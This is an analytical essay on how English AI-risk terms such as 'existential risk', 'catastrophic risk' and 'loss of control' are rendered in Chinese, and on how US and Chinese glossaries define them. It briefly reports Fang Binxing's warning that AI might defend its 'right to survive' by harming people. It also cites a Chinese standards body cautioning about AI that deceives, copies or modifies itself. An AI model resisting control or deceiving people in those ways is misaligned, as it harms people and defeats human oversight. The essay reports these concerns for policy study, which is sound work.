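English is no more precise. In *AI value alignment*, a World Economic Forum article, Larsen and Dignum (2024) define the term as ensuring that AI follows "shared human values and ethical principles". Like Gan and Peng, they assume that such values exist. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) surveys the goals that researchers had set for alignment, which range from obeying instructions to following intrinsic human values. A model that obeys every instruction will sometimes act against its user's values and more often against other people's.

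Yi and Xie also worked on that survey. They used "intrinsic human values" in their English title and the more specific "moral values" in their Chinese one.

"Values" can be political in English too. Schools in England, for instance, must promote "fundamental British values". But few people would think of that list when reading about AI alignment, because English-speaking governments haven't made it a test for chatbots. The Chinese government has made core socialist values such a test, so a Chinese reader who wonders whose values a chatbot should follow already knows one official answer.

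## Existential risk: the competing Chinese renderings

Most Chinese writers on AI translate "alignment" as duiqi, but "existential risk" has at least six competing translations. The main difficulty is that "existential" has several meanings in English, and Chinese uses different words for them.

The English word "existential" can refer to existence, as in logic, where an existential statement is a statement that something exists. It can also refer to survival, so a government that calls a hostile neighbour an "existential threat" fears that the neighbour will destroy the country. The word can also recall existentialist philosophy, as in "existential crisis", which is usually a private worry about whether life has any meaning.

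Chinese translators of "existential risk" have to choose between *shengcun* (生存), which means survival, and *cunzai* (存在), which means existence, a choice English speakers don't have to make. *Cunzai* also has philosophical associations, since existentialism is *cunzai zhuyi* (存在主义) and Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* is *Cunzai yu shijian* (存在与时间). Neither word covers all of Bostrom's definition, which includes futures where humanity survives but permanently loses its prospects.

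### Survival: shengcun fengxian

Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, says the usual Chinese translation of "existential risk" is shengcun fengxian (生存风险), "survival risk". He adds that Chinese writers mostly use it when translating or summarising foreign research, which they have not done often. He singles out one example, a long review of Ord's *The Precipice* published in the *Economic Observer*, a Chinese newspaper, on 15 April 2022. Gittings gives no figures, and his research is about nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics, so his judgement may not hold for writing on AI.

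There is some evidence for AI too. Wasil and Durgin included both duiqi and shengcun fengxian in their search terms for Chinese statements, but they didn't count how often the latter appeared. Their search could also have missed authors who prefer a different translation of existential risk.

Some authors add the suffix xing (性), which turns a noun into a description, roughly "of the survival kind". In *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk"), Wang Yanyu (2020), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote that Bostrom regards AI as one of the shengcunxing fengxian (生存性风险). He put the term in quotation marks and cited Bostrom's 2002 paper, but didn't define it. On the next page he called Alexey Turchin an "x-risks" researcher, leaving the abbreviation in English. Readers would need to know some English to realise that both terms refer to the same idea.

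Wang Yanyu's own term for the danger from very powerful AI is zhongda fengxian (重大风险), "major risk". He also describes a Chinese line of thought independent of Bostrom. In 1999 Liu Yidong proposed the concept of zhihui zhishi (致毁知识), "knowledge that leads to destruction", to study how science could produce disasters that people cannot prevent. The term refers to a kind of knowledge rather than an outcome, so it is not a translation of "existential risk". But it predates Bostrom's paper by three years, so Chinese scholars already had some vocabulary of their own for the subject.

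Shengcun fengxian, "survival risk", is easy to understand, though it has the same ambiguity as compounds with anquan, because the word before fengxian can name either the harm or the thing at stake. One list of AI risks that Wang Yanyu cites includes both shiye fengxian (失业风险), "unemployment risk", where unemployment is the harm, and yinsi fengxian (隐私风险), "privacy risk", where privacy is the thing at stake. Readers will presumably understand "survival risk" in the second way, because survival is not usually something to fear.

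The word shengcun ("survival") can leave it unclear whose survival is at stake. In business news, it often refers to a company's struggle to stay solvent, so an article headed "AI shengcun fengxian" could be about start-ups that are running out of money.

A translation of "existential risk" that uses shengcun (生存), "survival", could even refer to the survival of the AI. Wasil and Durgin quote the cybersecurity specialist Fang Binxing, who warned in 2020 that AI systems might come to defend their "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves. The Chinese was probably shengcunquan (生存权), which the Chinese government also uses for the human right to subsistence. In Fang's scenario, both humans and AI are fighting to survive, and the translation alone doesn't show whose survival a writer is worried about. Adding renlei (人类), "humanity", before shengcun makes this clear.

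### Existence: cunzai fengxian

Cunzai fengxian (存在风险), "existence risk", is the most literal translation and the most likely to be misread in a sentence. Cunzai is also a verb meaning "to exist" or "there is", and Chinese speakers often use it to say that something has a problem. Readers will therefore naturally take rengong zhineng cunzai fengxian (人工智能存在风险) to mean "AI has risks", which almost nobody disputes, even if the writer meant to warn about the end of humanity.

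*Cunzai* is also an ordinary verb, as in the title of a 2020 article by Mei Lirun that Wang Yanyu cites, *Rengong zhineng daodi cunzai shenme fengxian* (人工智能到底存在什么风险), "What Risks Does AI Actually Have?" Mei's answers include unemployment and loss of privacy. The title contains "AI", *cunzai* and *fengxian* in that order, but readers would not take it to mean existential risk in Bostrom's sense.

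The verb cunzai (存在) is less of a problem when another verb comes first, as in jiangdi cunzai fengxian (降低存在风险), "reduce existential risk". But a hurried reader might take this to mean "reduce existing risks", although that would normally need the particle de (的) after cunzai. The misreading would matter in debates about AI, where people worried about existing harms often argue with those worried about existential ones.

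The suffix xing helps more with cunzai than with shengcun. Cunzaixing fengxian (存在性风险) cannot mean "has risks", because cunzaixing is not a verb. But the longer form sounds academic. Mathematicians use cunzaixing when they prove that an equation has a solution, and other readers may think of Heidegger. A newcomer could reasonably guess that a cunzaixing risk is one whose existence is in doubt.

Gittings, Wasil and Durgin, and Wang Yanyu all give a form of shengcun for "existential", as does the Chinese translation of a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists in 2023. This small sample suggests that cunzai is less common.

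### Survival or ruin: cunwang fengxian

Cunwang (存亡) combines cun, "survive", with wang (亡), "perish". It is an old, solemn word for a moment that could end in either survival or ruin. *The Art of War* opens by calling war a matter of life and death and the road to cunwang. Cunwang fengxian (存亡风险) would therefore be a risk that decides whether we survive or perish.

There is little evidence that Chinese writers on AI use this term, but a Japanese translation of part of *The Precipice* uses the same two characters, 存亡. It translates existential risk as sonbō risuku (存亡リスク), with "risk" in katakana. The translator uses other terms for the extinction of a species and the collapse of civilisation, which Ord treats as separate ideas.

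The main drawback of cunwang is that it suggests the fate of a country. Chinese schoolbooks use it for the period when foreign powers threatened to carve up or conquer China, so a reader might think of the nation before humanity. Ord asks readers to keep "existential risk" for threats to the whole of humanity, not to one country or culture.

English speakers don't always follow his advice. *China's Perception of Existential Risk* (Gittings, 2024) found that searching online for "China" and "existential risk" mainly brings up Western politicians and commentators who call China an "existential threat" to their national security.

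### Crisis: shengcun weiji

Shengcun weiji (生存危机) means "survival crisis". Unlike the other candidates, it replaces the noun "risk" as well as the adjective. Bostrom writes mostly about disasters that have not happened and that people can try to prevent, some of which may be very unlikely. "AI shengcun weiji" sounds as if the emergency has already started and people have to respond to it. Like shengcun fengxian, shengcun weiji is also common in stories about failing companies.

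Shengcun weiji also differs by only one character from shenghua weiji (生化危机), "biochemical crisis", the Chinese title of *Resident Evil*, a video game series in which a company's virus turns people into zombies. Shengcun weiji was a possible term for Chinese material on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Nobody would confuse it with the game, but the resemblance would have made existential risk seem less credible, which matters to people who want officials to take human extinction seriously. Keeping fengxian instead of weiji removes most of the resemblance.

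### Extinction, and the statement of May 2023

Miejue (灭绝) is the ordinary word for extinction, and miejue fengxian (灭绝风险, "extinction risk") is the clearest of the candidates. It is the obvious choice for translating the best-known public warning about AI, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which uses the word "extinction" and not "existential". In this single-sentence statement, published in May 2023, the signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

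According to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023), the Chinese signatories were Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Journalists writing in English often said "existential" anyway. Bove (2023) used both words in a report on the statement. Fortune China published the report on 3 June with a Chinese version. Bove wrote that some experts thought it counterproductive to discuss AI's future "existential risks" while misinformation and bias were already doing damage, and that some suspected company bosses of using existential risks to distract from such problems. The Chinese version translates "existential risks" as miejue fengxian both times. It also translates AI's "world-ending capabilities" as mieshi fengxian (灭世风险), "world-destroying risk", which has the tone of a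 disaster film.

Miejue fengxian is a reasonable translation of Bove's term, though it would be a poor translation of Bostrom's, because Bove was reporting on a warning about extinction and used "existential" loosely to mean the same thing. The Chinese term is narrower than the English word, but a translation that also covered stagnation and dystopia would have added ideas that were not in the article.

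### What the scientists signed in Chinese

Five months later, two of the three Chinese signatories, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng, signed a statement that used a different term. It came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists near Oxford in October 2023, which Ya-Qin Zhang convened with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Yao also signed the statement, as did Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of AI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes it in both Chinese and English. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) published the same Chinese text on its website, placing it before the English.

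In English, the scientists wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version uses shengcunxing fengxian, the same term as Wang Yanyu's paper. It also includes dui quan renlei (对全人类), "to all humanity", so the term can't be mistaken for the risk that a start-up will fail.

The English says that AI "may" pose this risk, while the Chinese says that it "will" (将, jiang). This makes less difference than it seems to, since a risk that is certain to arise might still never lead to disaster. The translator also kept "may" in nearby sentences, including the one about AI escaping human control. The change was probably stylistic, but quoting only this sentence in Chinese would make the scientists sound surer than they were.

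The preceding sentences give Chinese readers some idea of how broad the term is. In them, the scientists mention weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, then warn that even aligned AI could damage or weaken existing social institutions. They base their conclusion about existential risk on all of these dangers, so a careful reader could infer that the term covers more than everyone dying.

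Later statements from the same series of meetings moved away from the term:

- In Beijing in 2024, the scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks" within our lifetimes, according to Wasil and Durgin, who quote the English.
- In Venice in September 2024, they wrote only of catastrophic risks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”* (2024) contains the official Chinese translation, which uses zainanxing (灾难性), "catastrophic".
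- In London in April 2026, they discussed "societal-scale harms" from AI-enabled attacks, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The Chinese report, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), has dafanwei weihai (大范围危害), "wide-scale harm".

The wording changed in English as well as Chinese, so difficulty translating "existential" probably doesn't explain the change. The London meeting also had a narrower subject, the spread of AI tools for cyberattacks and for the misuse of biology. The Venice statement still warned of outcomes that would be catastrophic for all of humanity, which is not much milder than "existential" unless the reader has Bostrom's definition in mind.

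### Would a permanent tyranny count?

Bostrom and Ord both count an inescapable worldwide dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, so a good way to test whether a translation keeps the definition is to check whether it covers this case. The judgments below are inferences from what the words ordinarily mean to a reader who has seen no definition.

| Rendering | What the tyranny looks like in its terms | Would a newcomer count it? |
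|---|---|---|
| shengcun fengxian, shengcunxing fengxian | People go on living, perhaps badly | Probably not |
| cunzai fengxian, cunzaixing fengxian | Humanity still exists | Probably not |
| cunwang fengxian | Free countries have fallen, but their people are alive | Possibly |
| miejue fengxian | The species has not died out | No |
| shengcun weiji | People struggle to live decently | Perhaps, once it has begun |

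Cunwang works best because wang can describe the fall of a country whose inhabitants survive. Wangguo (亡国) means the fall of a state, usually to a conqueror. The seventeenth-century scholar Gu Yanwu distinguished this from wang tianxia (亡天下), the fall of the whole civilised world. In wangguo one ruling house replaces another, while in wang tianxia morality collapses until people prey on each other. Like Bostrom's categories, Gu's distinction allows for people surviving the loss of nearly everything that mattered.

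Even texts that use this word don't always keep to Ord's definition. The Japanese translation gives the definition correctly and explains that a world like the one in George Orwell's *1984* would qualify if it lasted forever. But a few paragraphs later it describes a true existential catastrophe as the decisive moment when humanity fails to continue its own existence. A reader who remembered only that sentence would think the term meant extinction.

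In another respect, miejue fengxian is too broad. A biologist could use miejue for the gradual change of our descendants into another species, which Bostrom doesn't necessarily regard as a catastrophe.

"Existential risk" would not do very well on this test either. An English speaker who had never read Bostrom or Ord would probably take it to mean a threat to human existence, and might say that a tyranny doesn't count. Bostrom gave the phrase its wider meaning by defining it, and a Chinese author can do the same with shengcun fengxian. The Chinese term may need the definition more, because Chinese readers already know the word shengcun and have no reason to look it up, as some English readers would with "existential".

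How much this matters depends on the text. Wang Yanyu leaves the term undefined, but little is lost, because he introduces the subject by asking whether AI could surpass people, control them and threaten the survival of all humanity, so his readers will think about domination as well as death. An undefined shengcun fengxian would mislead readers much more in a book about humanity's long-term future, where dystopia needs a chapter of its own.

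### "Existential" where the Chinese says "actual"

Translators have also added "existential" when translating Chinese into English. In 2023 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a document on building a "global community of shared future". According to the official English version, whether human civilisation can survive the crises it faces has become "an existential issue that must be squarely faced". Gittings (2025) points out that the adjective in the Chinese text is xianshi (现实), which means only "actual" or "realistic".

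In writing on AI, xianshi can mean nearly the opposite of "existential". Wang Yanyu puts biased algorithms, fatal car crashes and online fraud under the heading of AI's xianshi risks, and discusses machines that might threaten humanity in a separate section on the future.

Gittings nevertheless thinks the passage conveys a challenge of existential proportions, and says it would be hard to find such a stark statement from any other major power. He is right that the idea doesn't depend on the adjective, since the sentence asks in ordinary words whether civilisation can survive. A search for "existential" in the English version would find this passage, while a search for shengcun fengxian in the Chinese would probably miss it, and neither result would show how much the authors cared about the subject.

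The passage seems to have had little influence on later Chinese writing. Gittings found that commentators on the document rarely mentioned its warning and wrote mostly about familiar themes such as opposing hegemony and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. He also surveyed the 2024 contents of six leading Chinese foreign affairs journals and found only a few articles that dealt, even to a limited extent, with the global crisis the document described.

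## Catastrophic and extreme risk in Chinese usage

"Catastrophic", "extreme" and "major" are much easier to translate into Chinese than "existential" because each has an everyday equivalent. Catastrophic risk is zainanxing fengxian (灾难性风险), extreme risk is jiduan fengxian (极端风险) and major risk is zhongda fengxian (重大风险). A newcomer will understand that all three are bad and won't associate them with existentialist philosophy. The English terms are also vaguer than Bostrom's "existential risk", so a translation has less precise meaning to preserve.

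### Three familiar words

Zainan (灾难) means a disaster, whether natural or man-made, and a disaster film is a zainanpian (灾难片). Unlike cunzai, it isn't also a verb. Engineers may already know the word from zainanxing yiwang (灾难性遗忘), "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. In Chinese as in English, "catastrophic" can describe a failure that kills no one, and it doesn't specify how many people suffer or whether they recover, so writers have to add this. The scientists' Venice statement, for example, adds "for all of humanity".

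Chinese specialists use "catastrophic" for the most extreme scenarios as well as for lesser disasters. Wasil and Durgin quote a paper by computer scientists at Peking University, who thought an "intelligence explosion" would by default be catastrophic. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang (2025) finds that the choice of term varies by academic field. Philosophers discuss an "existential problem", social scientists an "ontological risk" and scientists a "catastrophic risk". "Ontological risk" is rare in English and may be a translator's attempt at a Chinese term containing *cunzai*, which would suggest that this term is harder to translate than the one for "catastrophic".

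Jiduan (极端) means "extreme", as in jiduan tianqi (极端天气), "extreme weather". In finance, jiduan fengxian ("extreme risk") usually means the risk of a rare but very large loss, so some readers may assume that an extreme AI risk is unlikely. The word also appears in jiduan zhuyi (极端主义), "extremism". In a passage quoted by Tsinghua CISS, version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework warns that jiduan shili (极端势力), "extremist forces", could use AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction. A reader who had just seen that passage might briefly take jiduan fengxian to mean a risk from extremists, though the normal phrase for that would include zhuyi or shili.

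"Extreme" describes the size of a risk, but Wasil and Durgin also list the dangers they mean by it: biological weapons, new weapons of mass destruction and AI that escapes human control. The list is more informative than the adjective and is easy to translate.

Zhongda (重大) is the weakest of the three words and the most bureaucratic. Chinese officials often speak of fangfan huajie zhongda fengxian (防范化解重大风险), "preventing and defusing major risks". When Xi Jinping made this a priority in 2017, the main worry was financial debt. Factories also grade hazards by colour, and zhongda fengxian is the top grade, marked in red. Under a 2007 regulation on workplace accidents, a zhongda accident kills 10 to 29 people, seriously injures 50 to 99 or causes direct losses of 50 to 100 million yuan. An accident that kills 30 or more is tebie zhongda (特别重大), "especially major".

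Researchers nevertheless use zhongda fengxian for far larger dangers. Wang Yanyu, who prefers the term for the danger from very powerful AI, also made keji zhongda fengxian (科技重大风险), "major risk from science and technology", a keyword of his 2020 paper. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai's *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy", 2025) describes worries that frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, may bring zhongda fengxian. The same term could therefore mean a boiler explosion to a factory inspector and the end of human control to an AI researcher.

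Another term is "severe". The English text of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the Chinese developer Zhipu signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, refers to "severe risks". The obvious Chinese translation of "severe" is yanzhong (严重). A CISS essay collection, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026) ("Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Impact on International Security"), uses yanzhong to describe the danger of terrorists or criminal gangs misusing frontier AI.

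None of these words conveys permanence, the most important feature of Bostrom's definition. People can recover from a catastrophe, an extreme event or a major accident. If a translator replaces "existential" with any of these terms, the sentence is clear but loses the idea that humanity might never regain its prospects. The translation loses nothing if the English text also says "catastrophic".

### "Survival and development" in framework 2.0

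Version 2.0 of the governance framework expresses the most serious concern in its principle on loss of control, which includes the phrase yanfang weixie renlei shengcun fazhan de shikong fengxian (严防威胁人类生存发展的失控风险), literally "strictly guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten humanity's survival and development". The phrase uses none of the adjectives discussed above and no fixed term for existential risk.

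Shengcun here is the same word as in shengcun fengxian, but it is part of an ordinary description that specifies humanity's survival, so readers can understand the phrase without a definition.

Fazhan (发展), "development", may cover a kind of existential catastrophe that "extinction" leaves out. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and it would damage humanity's fazhan even if humanity survives. But the phrase doesn't require the damage to be permanent, and most Chinese readers will think first of economic development, which a long recession threatens. The drafters may not have had Bostrom in mind, because "survival" and "development" are an established pair in official Chinese. The government describes the rights to subsistence and development, shengcunquan (生存权) and fazhanquan (发展权), as the primary human rights.

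The phrase is also narrower than Bostrom's term in one way, because it covers only dangers from loss of control. It would not cover a dictator using perfectly obedient AI to rule the world forever.

The phrase is also grammatically ambiguous, because a Chinese description placed before a noun can pick out some members of a group or describe all of them. It could mean only those loss-of-control risks that threaten humanity, or it could mean that loss of control as such threatens humanity. Tsinghua CISS translate it as "any uncontrolled risks that could threaten the survival and development of humanity", which favours the first reading. However, "uncontrolled risks" suggests risks that nobody is managing, while the Chinese refers to the risk of losing control of AI.

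Other Chinese policy texts describe a danger instead of naming a category. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 document in which TC260 told providers of generative AI to pay attention to its "long-term risks" and asked them to be cautious about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, warned of risks to international security "and even human survival". Zeng Yi and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the report, and about 40 experts contributed.

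Descriptions like these are easy to understand, but a search for shengcun fengxian will miss them, along with the State Council's warning about civilisation. The descriptions also give officials no threshold for deciding when a risk is serious enough to count, though a group of American experts tried to supply one.

### Why Brookings and CISS wrote separate glossaries

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and CISS have held talks on AI and national security since October 2019. In these "Track II" talks, experts take part unofficially and do not negotiate for their governments. According to Brookings (2024), the two teams decided they needed parallel glossaries, one by each side, so that each could understand precisely what the other meant.

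Members of both teams explained this at a public event in January 2025, recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Dong Ting of CISS joined the project in 2023 through its working group on terminology. By then, she said, everyone agreed that AI risks needed managing, but it was unclear which risks they meant, and some were familiar cybersecurity problems that AI made worse. She said the aim was both to agree on definitions and to understand why the two sides define things differently. Her example was "meaningful human control", where comparing definitions revealed differences in technical tradition, security culture and attitudes to risk.

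Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, seemed to hope for a joint glossary. She pointed out that the five recognised nuclear powers had published one for nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions, and asked why China and the United States couldn't reach some consensus on one for AI. The glossaries so far are not joint, and a reader has to consult two documents to find out what both teams mean by a term. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the talks, misleadingly called them a "common glossary" at the same event.

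The teams published the first glossaries in August 2024 and added risk terms later. In Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, they discussed more than 20 terms, "including catastrophic risks and existential risks", according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). Each side then defined nine of them. Brookings added nine terms to the American glossary on 15 March, and CISS announced the Chinese ones a week later in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The nine American terms almost certainly include catastrophic and existential risk, and the nine Chinese terms presumably do too.

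Brookings added one more term on 20 January 2026. Tsinghua CISS published Part II of the Chinese glossary, which is about "loss of control", on the same day, so that was probably the term Brookings added.

The American team gave the two kinds of risk the same structure and changed only the scale.

| | Catastrophic risk | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| People permanently harmed | At least 20% of a nation's population | At least 20% of the world's population |
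| Infrastructure or livable environment made unusable immediately, though not necessarily permanently | At least 50% of the nation's | At least 50% of the world's |

The definitions join the two rows with "and/or", so an event qualifies if it meets either threshold. Brookings stresses that none of the glossary's definitions is official or authoritative.

The percentages probably come from nuclear strategy. For both definitions, the American team cites the same page of a book by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith on US defence planning in the 1960s. One estimate at that time was that, to deter a Soviet attack, the United States had to be able to destroy about a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet Union's people and half of its industry. The figures were therefore an estimate of what one government would find unbearable. The American team seems to have kept the percentages and, for existential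 risk, applied them to the whole world.

Su and Jia give a reason to be wary of this. They argue that comparing AI with nuclear weapons hides real differences in how AI works and affects the world, and that thinking in terms of the Cold War leaves out countries other than the two rivals. They were writing about global governance, not the glossary, but their first point applies here. A nuclear strike has a date and a number of victims, whereas people might lose control of AI gradually, without any single event that crosses a threshold.

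### What the thresholds include

China has about 1.4 billion people, so an event there becomes catastrophic under the population clause when it permanently harms 280 million of them. That is only 3.4% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, so the event would be catastrophic but not existential. Even permanent harm to everyone in China would affect only about 17% of humanity, which is below the threshold for existential risk.

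That threshold is about 1.64 billion people. Under the American glossary, an event that permanently harmed that many people would be existential, wherever they lived. For Bostrom, it would depend on whether humanity recovered. If the other 6.5 billion people were unharmed and rebuilt, the event would be one of the worst disasters in history but not an existential one.

Percentage thresholds also produce odd results for countries of different sizes. Permanent harm to 80,000 people would count as catastrophic if they all lived in Iceland, but permanent harm to 100 million people in China would not, because they are about 7% of its population.

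A disaster spread evenly across the world can avoid both labels. Suppose an event permanently harmed 19% of the people in every country. Almost 1.6 billion people would suffer, but under the population clause the event would be neither catastrophic nor existential. The reverse can't happen. The share of humanity harmed, H, is an average of the shares harmed in each country, weighted by population:

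H = s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + … + sₙhₙ

Here s is a country's share of the world's population, h is the share of its people who suffer permanent harm, and the values of s add up to 1. If every h is below 20%, H is below 20% too. So any event that is existential under the population clause is also catastrophic for at least one country.

The infrastructure clause differs even more from Bostrom's definition, because the damage can be temporary. A cyberattack that shut down half of the world's infrastructure for a week would count as existential under the American glossary, even if it fully recovered. Bostrom would call this risk global but endurable.

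| Event | American glossary | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| 280 million people in China permanently harmed | Catastrophic, not existential | Existential only if humanity's potential never recovers |
| 1.64 billion people worldwide permanently harmed | Existential | Existential only if humanity's potential never recovers |
| Half of the world's infrastructure unusable for a week | Existential | Not existential |
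| A war that kills 99% of humanity | Existential | Existential only if the survivors never recover |
| Permanent stagnation without mass injury | Probably neither | Existential |

The last row includes "probably" because the American definition doesn't specify what counts as permanent harm. The glossary more likely means death and injury, though someone could argue that people trapped forever in a stagnant or tyrannical world have also been permanently harmed.

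Parfit's two wars, one killing 99% of people and the other killing everyone, both easily pass the threshold in the American glossary, so they fall into the same category. Bostrom's category, however, depends on the difference between them.

Other English definitions don't settle the matter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) follows Bostrom closely. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, cites a 2015 definition that includes killing large parts of the world's population if the survivors lack the means to rebuild society to current living standards. On that definition, the loss of 1.64 billion people could be existential, depending on whether the survivors had the means to rebuild.

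A member of the American team used the term in yet another way two months before the team published its definition. At the January 2025 event, Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games for the talks, said the real concern about existential risk from AI was that machines might replace people in deciding when to start and escalate wars. She was answering a question about AGI, so she may not have meant this as a general definition.

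The meaning of "catastrophic" varies just as widely. Under the glossary's definition, a catastrophe in the United States starts at about 68 million people permanently harmed. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at just over 50 people killed or seriously injured, which is more than a million times lower. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called the English-language debate about how to define and distinguish severe AI hazards "divisive and often confusing".

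### Correct translations with different meanings

Zainanxing is a correct translation of "catastrophic", but a Chinese listener won't know from it that an American expert has a threshold of a fifth of a country's population in mind. Most Americans wouldn't know that either. The same problem arises when Chinese experts speak to foreigners in English. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that Xiao Qian called in April 2025 for cooperation on "the existential risks of AI". The American glossary had gained its definition a month earlier, but the phrase alone doesn't show whether she was using that definition.

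The paired glossaries contain simpler examples of terms that are translated correctly but defined differently. The Chinese glossary, which CISS published in English as *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), opens with weapons. It defines danyao (弹药), "ammunition", broadly enough to include cartridges for hunting and sport, while the American definition covers only ammunition for military use.

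"Loss of control" is the best example for AI, because shikong is a good translation and the two teams published their definitions on the same day. The American definition covers situations where people can't direct or oversee an AI system. The Chinese definition also includes any failure by the system to do what people intended. If a warehouse robot keeps delivering parcels to the wrong shelf while a supervisor watches and can switch it off, it is out of control by the Chinese definition and probably not by the American one. Even with a correct translation, negotiators who agreed to report every "loss of control" could therefore send each other very different lists.

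How much this matters depends on what people are trying to agree about. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, describes scientists and policymakers in Shanghai nodding gravely as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned that AI might threaten human survival. She thinks such apparent consensus hides a deeper problem. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks, though it calls the evidence scattered.

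The clearest agreement so far avoided these terms. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that humans should control decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Because the principle concerns who must make a particular decision, they didn't have to settle how many deaths make a catastrophe. Forrest credits the glossaries for this progress. They had come out less than three months earlier, but the timing alone is weak evidence that they helped, and they did not yet define catastrophic or existential risk.

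## Why some translators delayed or limited their work

The Brookings and CISS teams began defining their terms after people on both sides had used them for years. Effective altruists, whose movement paid for much of the early work on AI risk, worried about Chinese wording sooner. They argued about it publicly in 2018, and some concluded that most translation into Chinese should wait.

### Todd's case for waiting

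In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018), Benjamin Todd gave four reasons for delaying translation. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good. He spoke basic Chinese and had lived in China for almost a year.

Todd's first reason was that early messages are hard to take back, because old articles stay online and first impressions are difficult to change. He called this problem "lock in". Many people still thought 80,000 Hours was mainly about "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate, although it had often said otherwise. He thought the risk was especially high in China because of censorship. The 80,000 Hours career guide *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* adds that being blacklisted there would be almost irreversible for an organisation.

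Todd also thought that good Chinese wording was hard to find, because few people both wrote excellent Chinese and understood the movement well. Much of the English material was out of date too. *Doing Good Better*, a popular introduction by the philosopher Will MacAskill, was mostly about charity and global health. Todd and his colleagues had come to care more about catastrophic risks and new technologies, so even a perfect translation would have been a poor introduction to their worries about AI.

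His last reason was that mass outreach oversimplifies complex ideas. He preferred a few committed people to hundreds who had merely heard of the movement. In his example, a committed person might donate 20% instead of 2% and do so ten times as effectively, for 100 times the impact. These illustrative figures leave out the chance that some of those hundreds would later become committed.

Todd wanted people to write new material for Chinese readers instead of translating. He asked what MacAskill would have written if he had been Chinese. Such an author might quote Mozi, who taught universal concern (jian'ai, 兼爱) around 400 BC, instead of the contemporary philosopher Peter Singer. Todd suggested starting with conversations among a few people with relevant expertise. Once the group had about 100 members, they could write material and test it on each other before publishing anything.

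The weak point in his argument is the evidence for lock-in, which comes from Britain and the United States. The confusion about earning to give arose among people who shared English and much of a culture with the authors. It shows that mistakes last, but also that fluent writers make them, so waiting for better writers would reduce the risk without removing it.

### The Chinese name for effective altruism

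Todd's main example of a bad translation was youxiao lita zhuyi (有效利他主义), the first Chinese name for effective altruism. Youxiao means "effective", lita means "benefiting others" and zhuyi is "-ism". He complained that its word for altruism implied a lot of self-sacrifice, and that the name sounded obviously foreign and like a political ideology, which the government might not welcome.

The political complaint is about zhuyi, the ending of shehui zhuyi (社会主义), "socialism", and ziben zhuyi (资本主义), "capitalism". The ending isn't always political, since the Chinese word for existentialism has it too, but a foreign movement with zhuyi in its name could well make an official suspicious. Leaving it off gives youxiao lita, "effectively benefiting others", which sounds less like a doctrine.

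The complaint about self-sacrifice is a weaker objection to the translation, because lita zhuyi is the ordinary Chinese for "altruism", and English speakers also associate altruism with giving things up.

All three complaints are about the name's other associations, not its accuracy. Todd likewise objects that shengcun weiji, for "existential risk", resembles the title of a video game. About two weeks after his post, a reader asked in the comments whether anyone had newer Chinese terms for either idea, and no one replied there.

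### Objections to waiting

David Moss, another effective altruist, replied that most of Todd's reasons count against mass publicity and have little to do with translation. If *Doing Good Better* was out of date, he argued, the movement could write something newer in English and translate that. He also thought anyone worried about accuracy should prefer translations, because people writing their own versions could drift further from the original ideas.

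Todd answered that, in practice, people who translate material also share it widely. Moss said he knew several leaders of small groups who only wanted something to read with their members. He also doubted that there would ever be a final version of the ideas to wait for, since the next version would also need updating within a few years. This is a good objection to an open-ended delay, though a shorter delay could still avoid known mistakes.

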